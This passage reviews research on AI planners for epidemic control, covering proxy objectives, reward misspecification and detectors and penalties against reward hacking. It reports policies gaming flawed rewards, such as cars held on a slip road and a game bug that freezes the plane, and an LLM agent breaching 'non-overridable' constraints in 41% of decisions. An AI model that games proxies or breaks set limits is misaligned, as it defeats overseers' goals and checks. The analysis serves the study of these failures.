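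All of these figures come from the system's own world model, and, as the paper acknowledges, the real data come with no independent simulator to check them against. The world model was trained only on data up to September 2021, before Omicron appeared. According to an appendix, it overestimates Omicron hospitalisations, and one lesson helps by shrinking an estimate. Some of the improvement from 46.0% to 59.3% may therefore come from correcting the model's error rather than from choosing better measures.

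The team did check its synthetic COVID-19 results outside the world model in which the system had developed its plans. It ran the plans in the SEIR-type simulator that had generated the data. The full system cut hospitalisations by 22.0% in the world model and 25.5% in the simulator, and all six planning methods ranked in the same order in both. This is good evidence that the system wasn't exploiting quirks of its world model, but weaker evidence about real epidemics, because the world model had learned from that same simulator.

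The other headline figure, an average cut of about 16% across six language models, also comes from the synthetic data. It compares each model with lessons to the same model without tools or lessons, not to past government measures. The cut ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 29.8% for GPT-4o. Plans from Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models tested, led to the fewest hospitalisations with or without lessons, so a more capable model didn't reliably produce a better plan.

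Lessons from one setting can also do harm in another. When the team applied lessons from the Omicron data to five states in the synthetic epidemic, average hospitalisations rose by 12.1%, and Nevada's rose by 29.5%. According to the Omicron lessons, stricter measures would achieve little, which was bad advice for a first wave in a population with no immunity. The team therefore recommends a separate set of lessons for each setting. That is difficult with a new pathogen, because officials most need advice in the early weeks, when the system has the least to learn from.

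The prompt describes the protocol constraints as "non-overridable", but only 59% of the agent's proposals stayed within them across 2,640 decisions on the real US data. Another 39% were mild violations, in which the agent kept masks and testing in place as a wave declined, after the constraints required relaxing them. The team classes the remaining 2% as unsafe and sends them to a person for approval. A rule in a prompt influences a language model but does not guarantee that it complies, so ordinary software has to enforce any limit that must never be crossed, by rejecting proposals that exceed it.

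### Which comparisons hold up

The most informative experiments in these papers change one part of a system and keep the simulator the same. The mayor study changes its paragraph on epidemics. In an appendix, *EpiWorld* replaces the language model with a simple rule that works with the same tools and constraints and sets restrictions in proportion to the severity of the epidemic.

The rule cut hospitalisations by 21.4%, the language model alone by 36.5% and the language model with lessons by 39.3%. Average strictness was nearly the same in all three, so the agent did better by choosing when and where to restrict, not by restricting more. The rule is a harder baseline to beat than the scripted plans that Kompella and colleagues used, but it is still a single rule in a synthetic epidemic. A health department with time to tune the thresholds might close some of the gap.

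Comparisons with history are much less reliable. Shi and colleagues compare a simulated plan with recorded outcomes, which mixes the effect of the plan with the error in the simulator. *EpiWorld* avoids this problem by scoring past measures and new plans in the same model, but the result then depends on how accurately that model represents people's responses to measures. Its uncertainty ranges are also too narrow, as those meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained about 68%.

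### Changing the words

When an agent's goal is written as text, its exact wording can affect the plan. None of the three studies reports rewording the goal while keeping its meaning, which would be an easy test. The closest evidence comes from studies in which language models play ordinary people.

In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) simulated a town of 100 people, using a 2023 version of ChatGPT to decide each day whether each resident would stay at home. Replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" it in the prompt made no significant difference. The share of people going out fell by about ten percentage points, for the same number of cases, when "knows" was replaced with "learns". The researchers had predicted this, since someone who has just learned about a virus might well be more cautious.

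The researchers also replaced the line saying that residents work to support themselves with one saying that they have enough savings but go to work anyway. They expected this to keep more people at home, but more went out. They don't know why, though they suggest the model may have assumed that these residents enjoyed their jobs. Similarly, someone writing a goal for a policymaking agent could add a sentence meant to make it more cautious and end up making it less so.

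Newer models haven't removed the problem. Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models*, asked three recent models to predict the behaviour of people who inject drugs in Chicago. Each of 224 profiles appeared twice, once with stable housing and once homeless. The team then paraphrased the prompt, intending to keep its meaning. Paraphrasing changed the sign of the predicted effect of homelessness in 7–43% of profile-outcome pairs, depending on the model and the prompt. The researchers had minimised the models' random variation, so chance is unlikely to explain much of this.

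Predicting how one person behaves is a different task from setting restrictions for a city, and a policymaking agent with clear case numbers may be steadier. But Mao and colleagues also found that when they asked the models outright how two factors were related, the answers agreed with the research literature 82–93% of the time, while the behaviour the same models generated reproduced only 46–68% of those relationships. An agent could likewise explain epidemic growth correctly and then choose a restriction that ignores it, which is one reason to judge a plan separately from its explanation. This may also be why the paragraph on epidemics helped the simulated mayor. GPT-5 nano could probably have explained that infections lead to more infections, but it acted on this sooner when the prompt stated it.

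## What goes wrong when the plan's goal is only a stand-in for what people want?

Governments in an epidemic want to prevent death, illness, poverty, lost schooling and loneliness, but they have up-to-date figures for only a few of these. A planning program has to use the available figures, so its goal is a proxy objective.

### What the available numbers miss

The number of reported cases depends on how many people are tested as well as how many are infected. PandemicSimulator tests 2% of residents without symptoms and 30% of those with symptoms each day. At those rates, 100 infected residents without symptoms and 50 with symptoms would produce about 17 positive tests a day. Halving both rates would halve that count without slowing the epidemic. A program scored on keeping reported cases low would get its best score by testing nobody, if it could set the testing rate.

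Hospital figures are harder to distort, but they arrive later and leave out the effects on other patients. A hospital can free beds by postponing operations, which improves the occupancy figure but harms the patients whose operations are delayed. PandemicSimulator can't represent that harm because Kompella and colleagues left other illnesses out of it. It also doesn't model the learning pupils lose when the simulated school closes, although the closure adds to the daily penalty for restrictions.

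The strictness of a restriction is easy to record because a government knows which orders it has issued, but it is a poor measure of hardship. A stay-at-home order does less damage when the state replaces lost wages, but it is equally strict with or without the payments. If a program is scored on strictness, recommending the payments does not improve its score.

Totals also don't show who bears a loss. A 5% fall in national income could mean that everyone loses 5% of their income, or that one person in twenty loses all of it.

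People, too, distort a number once it becomes a target. In early April 2020 the British health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by the end of the month. On 1 May he announced about 122,000 for the last day of April. Roughly 40,000 of these were kits that the government had posted to homes or sent to other sites that day, whether or not anyone had used them. A month later David Norgrove, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, complained to Hancock in a letter that the testing figures seemed designed to look as large as possible, even if that made them harder to understand. The target did some good, because testing grew several-fold during April, but the last part of the increase came partly from a change in what counted as a test.

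*Decision-making for foot-and-mouth disease control* (Probert, Shea and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes between fundamental and means objectives. A fundamental objective is what the decision-maker ultimately wants, such as fewer infections. A means objective is worth pursuing only because it helps achieve a fundamental one. Testing is a means objective, and a mailed test kit does nothing to reduce infections until somebody uses it.

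### Three ways to get the goal wrong

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what learning algorithms do with flawed goals in four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, responding to COVID-19, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they wrote a reward function to serve as the true goal and one or more flawed versions to serve as proxies. They trained programs on a proxy alone, then scored them on the true goal. Outside an experiment, nobody has the true goal as a formula, because if they did, they would train on it directly.

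Pan and colleagues sort the flaws into three kinds. The pandemic examples here are additions to theirs.

| Kind of error | Traffic example | Pandemic example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights: the formula counts the right things in the wrong proportions | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Treating a death as only slightly worse than an infection |
| Wrong concept: the formula measures something else in place of the goal | Average speed in place of journey time | Reported cases in place of infections |
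| Wrong scope: the formula covers only some places or times | Speed on motorways but not on local streets | Infections in one state, or only up to a fixed date |

Errors of scope have already appeared in containment research. Belgian exit plans let infections rise just before the simulation ended, and US state agents diverted travellers to other states.

The boundary between wrong weights and wrong concepts is less clear. Pan and colleagues class a formula that leaves out political cost as a wrong concept, but it can also be described as giving political cost a weight of zero.

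### Nine flawed goals

The team tested nine proxies. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task, and checked whether larger networks did worse on the true goal.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true score fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration counts too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes count too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
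| Traffic | Speed replaces journey time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Health counts too little | Weights | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes | No |

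Five of the nine proxies led to a worse result on the true goal as the networks grew, and in four of those the change was sudden. In the clearest case, average speed was the stand-in for average journey time. The program controlled cars that had to join a busy motorway from a slip road. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down for the few joining, but average journey time became much worse because the passengers on the slip road never arrived.

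Pan and colleagues call a jump like this a phase transition. Such jumps make small-scale testing less reassuring. A team that had tried only the smaller networks would have seen sensible driving and a steadily improving score, with little warning of what a larger network would do.

The count of five also depends on how the researchers made the programs more capable. The table counts the Riverraid proxy that undervalues smooth movement as harmless, but when the team trained a program on it for longer, the true score rose at first and then fell. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true score.

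A flawed goal can also produce good results. The second Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true goal was the game's score. Larger networks survived so much longer that they scored more points anyway. However, some programs found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely by doing nothing.

A program can do badly on the real goal even when its designer has chosen a number that tracks that goal. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between each proxy and the true goal over 30 simulated runs. In most cases it was clearly positive, even where the program went on to do badly on the true goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain that a designer chooses a number that tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour, and an optimiser then finds unusual behaviour. For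 example, faster traffic usually means shorter journeys because human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road permanently. Similarly, records from past epidemics can show that a number tracked people's welfare under the measures that governments tried, but a program may choose different ones.

### A worked example

The COVID-19 task uses PandemicSimulator, with a population and infection rates based on data from Austin, Texas. The proxy counts infections and the strictness of restrictions, and the true goal adds political cost. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the weights for a later version of the task as 10 for infections, 0.1 for the restriction stage and 0.01 for changes of stage. The true goal gives political cost a weight of 10, the same as infections.

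Suppose a program can hold restrictions at stage 1 or raise them to stage 4. Raising them would cut the infection measure from 0.05 to 0.01, but would also raise the measure of political cost from 0 to 0.2. The weights in this table come from the benchmark. The other values are illustrative, and the table omits the small penalty for changing stage.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 |
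| Restrictions | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.40 |
| **Cost under the proxy** | **0.60** | **0.50** |
| Political cost | 0 | 10 × 0.2 = 2.00 |
| **Cost under the true goal** | **0.60** | **2.50** |

A program trained on the proxy chooses stage 4, which is by far the worse choice under the true goal. The gap comes almost entirely from the political weight. At a weight of 10, a political score of just 0.01 would cancel the advantage of stage 4.

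The same numbers may explain why under-weighting health did no harm in the experiments while omitting political cost did. Under the proxy, stage 4 scores better as long as the weight on infections is above 7.5, so mistakenly lowering that weight from 10 to 8 doesn't change the decision. Under the true goal, stage 1 scores better whenever the weight on political cost is above 0.5, so dropping that weight from 10 to zero does change the decision. An error matters if it moves a weight past the point where the best choice changes, which an official can't tell from the size of the error alone. Pan and colleagues tried only one error of each kind in the COVID-19 task.

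### Was the early plan a failure?

The plan that Pan and colleagues classify as misaligned did well on both health and the economy. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. The team objects that it imposed strict measures while intensive-care use was still low, and warns that people who see no clear signs of an epidemic may respond with unrest.

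Acting early is often good epidemic control. In the earlier SEIR example, infections double about every 12 days without restrictions and halve about every 15 days under full restriction. A government that acts when 100 people are infectious needs about 30 days of full restriction to bring the number down to 25. If it waits 48 days, 1,600 people are infectious and it needs about 90 days, with many more infections in total. But when a government acts early, almost nobody is in hospital yet, so critics can cite the empty wards as evidence that the restrictions are unnecessary.

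Kompella and colleagues similarly write that the ideal response to a new disease would be to stop all non-essential contact until the last infected person has recovered, but that the window for doing so at little economic cost is very small. Their reward function has no political term, so the early plan would probably have scored well on it.

Another experiment raises the same doubt. When Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing in the simulated population, the program's proxy score stayed about the same and its true score fell slightly. The true goal differs from the proxy only by the political term, so that term must account for the fall. With more tests, the program could presumably detect infections before the public noticed them and act sooner, which most health officials would regard as the purpose of testing.

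There is still a case for counting political cost if it stands for public consent. People whose businesses have to close because of a danger they can't see are entitled to a justification, and a plan that ignores their consent leaves out something important. If political cost instead stands for the risk that angry people will stop following the rules, the simulator should model that risk directly. PandemicSimulator already gives each resident a chance of flouting the rules in any given hour, and researchers could make that chance rise with public anger. The program would then learn that unpopular measures achieve less.

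If the term stands for the government's popularity, the public seems to have little reason to want it in the goal. A penalty for restricting people while hospital wards look quiet pushes the program toward plans that wait until the wards fill up.

### A harsher description of the same policy

Later papers present the proxy-trained policy as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with a reference policy that imitates a mixture of real government strategies and hand-written ones. Scores on the true goal are negative, and closer to zero is better. The reference policy scored −12.26, the policy trained on the proxy scored −29.57, and a policy trained directly on the true goal scored −2.65. They define reward hacking as doing worse on the true goal than the reference policy, which the proxy-trained policy did.

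Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, write that the proxy-trained policy keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. That could describe a short lockdown before an epidemic takes off, which avoids a longer one later, or a plan that keeps people at home for months after the danger has passed, which almost anyone would call a failure. Pan and colleagues report low average restrictions, so their policy was closer to the first, although "keeps restrictions high" sounds more like the second.

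Both descriptions may be accurate, because the teams trained different networks. The two later teams began with a network that already imitated the reference policy, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained theirs for 100 rounds, compared with 260 for Laidlaw and colleagues. A permanent lockdown would also do poorly on the proxy, which penalizes every day of restriction, so a policy that locked down permanently might not have finished learning. The total scores can't show whether both descriptions are accurate, because they combine political cost with everything else. Separate scores for infections, restrictions and political cost, along with a day-by-day chart of the restriction stage, would show this.

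Both later teams also chose their training settings partly to make sure that reward hacking would occur. That is reasonable in a benchmark for testing remedies, which needs a failure to fix, but it makes their results poor evidence of how often a containment plan would go wrong in this way.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues summarise the task's purpose as balancing economic and health outcomes, which the proxy already measures. Someone who read only that summary could conclude that the proxy was the right goal and that including political cost was the mistake.

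In the diabetes task, the same treatment could count as a success in one paper and as reward hacking in another, depending on which formula is labeled the true goal. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true goal, taking the position of a patient who struggles to pay. They put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall, which counted as misalignment. All three later papers reverse the labels, so a program that saves money but worsens the patient's health counts as the failure.

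So two of the five failures, the early lockdown and the expensive insulin, are failures only if one accepts the researchers' choice of true goal. The cars stuck on the slip road are a failure whether or not one accepts it. In all three cases, stronger optimisation worsened something the formula had left out. That is a good reason to expect a containment program to sacrifice whatever its goal omits, but the experiments can't establish how much the omitted thing should have counted.

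### Who should choose the goal?

Veterinary researchers have studied this question in more detail than most, because foot-and-mouth disease sets the interests of farmers and exporters against each other. The disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs, and countries that detect it face bans on their exports. Probert and colleagues simulated an outbreak in Cumbria, in northern England, with 7,837 farms, ten of them infected at the start. They compared seven responses. Three involved only culling, either on infected farms alone, on farms with dangerous contacts, or on every farm within 3 kilometres. The other four added vaccination within 3 or 10 kilometres, with or without later removal of the vaccinated animals.

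Researchers simulated up to seven outbreak responses, about 100 times each, in each of five established simulation models from teams in several countries. They then ranked the responses by the length of the outbreak, the number of animals culled, and the combined cost of compensation and vaccine. The best response changed with the measure.

Culling every susceptible animal across a wide area can end an outbreak quickly, which lifts trade bans and benefits exporters. It can also ruin farmers inside the area, whose animals may have been healthy. *Quantifying the Value of Perfect Information in Emergency Vaccination Campaigns* predicts that severe culling will look best when the goal is a short outbreak, and that mass vaccination will look better when the goal is to save livestock. Its cost formula sets the cost at £1,000 for each culled cow, £100 for each culled sheep and £20 for each vaccination,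 so culling one cow costs as much as vaccinating 50 animals. The formula has no term for lost exports or the distress of a farmer who loses a herd.

The ranking in the Cumbrian study also depended on how the researchers summarised the 100 runs. Suppose that culling only infected farms ends nine outbreaks in ten in 40 days, but the tenth lasts 200 days. The average is 56 days. If wider culling always takes 60 days, it is worse on average but much better in the worst case. Even if everyone agrees that the goal is a short outbreak, someone still has to decide whether to minimise the average or the worst case. The same choice arises with the French lockdown policies from Colas and colleagues, whose moderate average death tolls came from a mixture of very good and very bad outcomes.

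Better science can reduce disagreement between models, but not disagreement about goals. An exporter and a sheep farmer could accept the same forecast and still want different responses. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, another study of foot-and-mouth disease, concludes that choosing the objective should ideally involve everyone with a stake in the outcome. In *Impact of Stakeholders Influence, Geographic Level and Risk Perception on Strategic Decisions*, Marsot, Rautureau and colleagues (2014) note that governments don't choose on purely economic or epidemiological grounds. They model a French decision-maker under pressure from the government, the food industry and public opinion, each of which measures the damage differently.

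Even after everyone has been consulted, someone still has to decide how much each group should count. Exporters have trade associations to speak for them, but schoolchildren don't, and they can't vote. The researchers who set the pandemic weights were building a test for learning algorithms and had no mandate to decide what a lockdown is worth. Elected officials have that mandate, so they are the best candidates to set the weights, but they have a personal interest in how heavily a plan counts political cost. That is a reason to publish this weight separately, so that opponents and journalists can challenge it.

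It may also be better to leave public trust out of the formula and handle it separately. Probert and colleagues treat openness and public confidence as process objectives, which concern how a government makes decisions and don't directly affect which response it chooses. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak, for example, British officials met with stakeholders every Friday. A government that wants to act before hospital wards fill up could likewise explain why to the public, instead of instructing a program to avoid early action.

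Whoever chooses the weights will need them in a form they can judge. Few ministers could say whether infections should have a weight of 10 or 5, but they and the public can decide whether to accept a given number of extra infections in exchange for looser restrictions. For example, if the infection measure is the share of the population infected, a weight of 10 on infections and 0.1 on restrictions means that lowering restrictions by one stage is worth one extra infected person in every hundred.

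## Can a faulty goal be detected, contained or repaired?

Wide consultation can improve a goal, but the final formula may still leave out things people care about. Researchers have therefore tried detecting policies that exploit a flawed formula, limiting how far a policy can move from accepted practice, and using people's judgements to correct the formula. Most of their pandemic tests reuse the PandemicSimulator task in which the formula omits political cost, so the "true score" still depends on the researchers' debatable choice of true goal.

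### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues created a benchmark for detecting problematic policies. They trained policies with networks of different sizes, and one of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous according to its true score. Excluding the ambiguous ones left 13 pandemic policies, six of them problematic. The detector is given a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not the best possible, and must give every other policy a suspicion score without access to the true scores.

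The team's detectors measure how differently the trusted and unknown policies would act. The simulator runs the unknown policy, and each day the detector compares the probabilities that the two policies give to tightening, holding or relaxing restrictions in that day's situation. Suppose the trusted policy has an 80% chance of holding, the unknown policy has an 80% chance of tightening, and each gives a 10% chance to each of its other two moves. The Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, is then 0.33 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a similar measure with a different formula. The detector scores the whole epidemic by taking either the average of the daily distances or their range, which is the gap between the largest and the smallest.

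The main measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. Six problematic and seven acceptable policies make 42 pairs, so each percentage reflects how many of those pairs the detector ranked correctly.

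| Detector | AUROC | Pairs in the right order (of 42) | False alarms when it catches all six (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Jensen–Shannon | 45.2% | 19 | 5 |
| Average Hellinger | 59.5% | 25 | 4 |
| Range of Hellinger | 88.1% | 37 | 1 |

The last column follows from F1, a second score the team published, which combines missed cases and false alarms at the best possible cut-off.

Nothing about the three detectors shows in advance which one will work. All three compare the same probabilities in reasonable ways, yet one did slightly worse than chance and another did well. The best pandemic detector was also the worst on one of the four traffic tasks, where it scored 57.1% and both averages scored 74.6%. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The sample is also small. A detector with no skill would put 37 or more of the 42 pairs in the right order about once in 90 attempts,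 so the 88.1% is probably not luck, but it is the best of three results, which makes luck more likely than that figure suggests.

The false-alarm counts are also optimistic, because they assume the best cut-off, and finding it requires knowing which policies are problematic. An official with one new policy and no such labels would have to guess the cut-off.

A more basic difficulty is that these detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, not whether it is harmful. Any policy that improves on the trusted one must also differ from it, so distance alone can't separate an improvement from an exploit. The best detector put only five pairs of policies in the wrong order, but all five came from one false alarm, an acceptable policy that it rated more suspicious than five of the six problematic ones. A high score is therefore a good reason to look at a plan more closely, but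 not to reject it.

The detector could also be used during training, to penalize a policy whenever it triggers the alarm. Pan and colleagues warn that the detector would then have to withstand a training process that can find ways around it, because avoiding the alarm may be easier than behaving well.

### Staying close to past practice

A faulty goal can be contained without anyone identifying the flaw. Laidlaw and colleagues first define a correlated proxy, using the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy. Each of these gets one score from the proxy and one from the true goal. Each set of scores is then standardized by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation, r, is the average product of the two standardized scores, and a formula counts as a correlated proxy if r is above zero.

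Requiring a positive correlation excludes formulas that nobody would have chosen, such as the goal with its sign reversed. Reward hacking means doing worse than the reference policy, so a merely mediocre policy doesn't count.

This definition suggests a remedy. The correlation holds in the situations the reference policy reaches, so training should discourage the new policy from spending much time elsewhere. In place of the proxy score alone, the program maximises

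proxy score − λ × √χ²

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's situations differ from the reference policy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate χ², take each kind of situation and divide the share of time the new policy spends there by the share the reference policy spends there. Average these ratios over the new policy's time and subtract one. The shares count early days slightly more than later ones, and researchers call the full set of shares an occupancy measure.

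Suppose the reference policy spends 10% of its time under strict restrictions with few infections, and a new policy spends 50% of its time there. Then

χ² = 0.5 × (0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × (0.5/0.9) − 1 = 1.78

and its square root is 1.33. If the reference policy had spent only 1% of its time there, the square root would be 4.9. If it had never been there, χ² would be infinite. So the penalty is mild for doing more of something familiar and severe for doing something almost unprecedented.

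The theory also gives the strength of the penalty, λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy score under the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.6, λ is 0.8σ. To be worth adopting, the new policy would have to raise its average proxy score by more than 1.07σ in the first case above and by more than 3.9σ in the second. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the gain in proxy score exceeds the penalty, the true score has also improved, but they don't prove that any policy meets this condition.

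Developers of language models already use a related penalty, but it compares the actions of two policies rather than the situations that result. In an epidemic, small differences in action add up. A policy with a 10% chance of lifting a lockdown each day keeps it for ten days on average, while one with a 5% chance keeps it for 20, even though the two act almost identically on any given day.

### How much the penalty recovers

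Laidlaw and colleagues tested several versions of the penalty on the pandemic task. Scores closer to zero are better, and each is the median of five training runs.

| Policy | True score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy with no penalty | −29.57 |
| Reference policy | −12.26 |
| Best penalty on actions | −12.20 |
| Best χ² penalty on situations | −10.68 |
| Best penalty on situations | −10.24 |
| Trained on the true goal | −2.65 |

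The penalty on situations prevents the collapse, even though the program never had access to the missing term. But the best penalised policy closes only 2.02 points, about a fifth, of the 9.61-point gap between the reference policy and training on the true goal. The same family of methods closed more than four-fifths of the gap in the traffic and diabetes tasks. The best pandemic result also came from measuring distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, not the χ² divergence that the theory supports.

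The penalty on actions left the policy almost unchanged, which is safe but gives a government little improvement over its old plan.

The researchers tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true score. This shows what the method can do with ideal tuning, but a government without a formula for its true goal couldn't tune it this way. A later replication suggests that the tuning matters. In April 2026 Liu and colleagues, whose version of the task supplied the weights in the earlier worked example, trained a policy with the χ² penalty and the original team's code. It scored −12.84, worse than the −12.01 they measured for the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. They also tried nine other penalty strengths, all within a narrow range, and only two produced policies that beat the reference policy.

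### Training against the worst plausible goal

Liu and colleagues' own method, max-min optimisation, assumes that the true goal is unknown. It treats as a candidate every formula whose correlation with the proxy, under the reference policy, equals an assumed value r. It then trains the policy to make its lowest score across these candidates as high as possible, so that the policy does tolerably well whichever one is the true goal.

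The set contains infinitely many formulas, but the team found the worst one with algebra, which avoids a search. Roughly speaking, it gives low scores to situations that the new policy reaches more often than the reference policy does, unless the proxy scores those situations highly. The program then maximises

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

where G is the gain in proxy score over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations.

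This looks much like the earlier penalty, with two changes. First, the penalty is much stronger when the correlation r is low. Its weight relative to the proxy gain rises from about 0.5 when r is 0.9 to about 10 when r is 0.1, whereas the earlier λ rises only from about 0.4σ to σ. Second, subtracting G² removes the penalty for changes that the proxy gain itself accounts for.

A variant called linear max-min narrows the set of possible goals by assuming that the true goal is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as infections and the restriction stage, with unknown weights. The worst formula is then a short list of weights that an official can read.

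The results for the pandemic task are easier to interpret with the proxy score alongside the true score. The two goals differ only in political cost, so subtracting one score from the other shows how much of it each policy incurred.

| Policy | Proxy score | True score | Political cost incurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −12.01 | −12.01 | 0 |
| χ² penalty | −10.61 | −12.84 | 2.23 |
| χ² penalty with a better estimate of the situations reached | −11.06 | −11.06 | 0 |
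| Max-min | −11.01 | −11.01 | 0 |
| Linear max-min | −5.93 | −9.90 | 3.97 |

Max-min beat the reference policy by one point. It did no better than the χ² penalty once Liu and colleagues had improved the estimate that the penalty uses, since the two true scores differ by less than the variation between runs. That estimate comes from a second neural network, which learns to distinguish the situations the new policy encounters from those the reference policy encounters. The original method trains this network only briefly in each round, and Liu and colleagues trained it for longer. On this task, the longer training seems to have improved the true score about as much as the new theory did.

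### Which goals the worst case leaves out

After training, the team calculated the worst weighted formula for each policy, this time including political cost among the quantities. For the max-min policy, political cost had zero weight in the worst formula. The policy never incurred any, so penalizing it would not have lowered the score. The zero describes only what one policy did in one simulator, so an official could not conclude from it that political cost doesn't matter or that the proxy was complete.

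The linear version has the opposite problem. Its training varied only the weights on the proxy's three quantities. Under the worst formula of that kind, its policy still beat the reference policy by 0.65 standard deviations. When the team added political cost to the list, the new worst formula weighted it most heavily, and the policy scored 0.17 standard deviations below the reference. In terms of the earlier classification, linear max-min protects against wrong weights but not against a missing concept. Its true score was still the best of the group because its gains on infections and restrictions outweighed the political cost, but nothing in the training kept that cost from being larger.

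Max-min also depends heavily on the assumed correlation, r. The team trained policies with values of r from 0.1 to 0.9. Values of 0.7 and above gave true scores between −11.01 and −11.20. All six values from 0.1 to 0.6 did worse than the reference policy, with scores between −13.15 and −19.27. The team chose 0.7 because it gave the best worst-case score, which is fairer than tuning r on the true goal. But they also say that no principled way to choose r exists. They suggest starting with a moderate value, because 0.3 or 0.4 worked well in two other tasks. In the pandemic task, those two values gave the worst results of the nine tested.

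More cautious assumptions led to worse plans, which is odd because a program that copied the reference policy would score exactly zero against every formula in the set, and training started from a copy of that policy. The best max-min policy had a worst-case score of −63, and the one trained with r at 0.1 scored about −74,000, so training moved from a safe answer to a much worse one by its own measure. The mathematical guarantee that caution is safe applies to the ideal solution, which these networks didn't find.

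### A gap that past records can't reveal

The reference policy's two scores in the table are identical, which suggests that it incurred almost no political cost. The proxy and the true goal would then have agreed almost perfectly in every situation it reached. Anyone who checked the proxy against records of those situations would have found a correlation close to 1 and no sign that a term was missing.

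This is a problem for both methods, because a high correlation weakens the penalty. At r = 1, λ is zero. The only remaining protection is the theory's condition that the new policy must never enter a situation that the reference policy never enters, and enforcing it depends on the second neural network. Liu and colleagues report that in the pandemic task the network found no such situations for any policy. But the policy with the original χ² penalty and the linear max-min policy both incurred political costs that the reference policy had avoided, so they must have reached situations that were at least extremely rare in its records. The team says that the network may need more training, or may be unable to detect rare events.

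A real government could face the same problem. Suppose no past plan closed schools for more than three months, and the harm to pupils rises steeply after that. In past records, a count of infections and days of restriction would track people's welfare well. But those records would contain no information about longer closures, which a program might propose.

### Repairing the formula from comparisons

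A designer usually repairs a faulty formula by hand. They train a policy, watch what it does, edit the formula and start again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate this with a method called preference-based reward repair. It keeps the designer's formula and adds a correction, which a neural network learns from people's choices between plans. Each round has four steps:

1. The program trains a policy on the current formula.
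2. The simulator runs that policy and a reference policy, which produces pairs of simulated epidemics.
3. A judge says which epidemic in each pair went better.
4. The program adjusts the correction so that the formula agrees with the judge's choices.

Pairing the new policy with the reference policy focuses the judge on the behaviour that the flawed formula currently encourages. If the program has learned to exploit a gap in the formula, the judge will see the exploit in the next round. This is a clear advantage over checking the formula against past records.

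Many corrections can be consistent with a single choice by the judge, so the method adds two preferences. The correction should stay near zero where the original formula already agreed with the judge. Where the formula was wrong, the correction should lower the score of the rejected epidemic and leave the preferred one alone, because designers tend to overlook bad behaviour that scores well more often than they undervalue good behaviour. In the earlier example, the proxy gave early strict restrictions a cost of 0.50 and mild ones a cost of 0.60. If the judge prefers the mild plan, the correction raises the cost of strict restrictions at low infection levels until it exceeds 0.60. The two preferences fade over successive rounds so that the judge's choices can eventually override them.

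In the pandemic task, the repaired formula led to better policies after two updates than any of the rival methods, which included learning a formula from scratch and the penalties from Laidlaw and colleagues. The final policy also beat the reference policy. Performance was steadier than with the other methods, some of which got worse as they received more comparisons. Training on the repaired formula for longer did not make the policy worse in the pandemic task, but it eventually did in the diabetes task. The pandemic result is an average of only three runs.

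A program simulated the judge who made the choices. It compared the two epidemics' true scores and added some randomness, so it usually chose the epidemic with the higher score. The team says that collecting so many choices from experts would have been prohibitively expensive. Simulated judges are standard in this field, and the team also tested noisier ones. But the program used the true goal, including the exact weight on political cost, to score each whole epidemic. A human expert might not know that weight or be able to take in a whole epidemic.

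A human judge would have to compare two simulated epidemics of 192 days each, and the simulator produces 312 numbers for every day. Somebody would have to summarise those numbers, and the repair could then account only for what the summary included. It couldn't account for a harm that the simulator leaves out, such as lost learning. The method also doesn't settle whose choices count. If an exporter and a sheep farmer judged the same simulated outbreaks differently, a single correction fitted to both would be a compromise that neither had agreed to.

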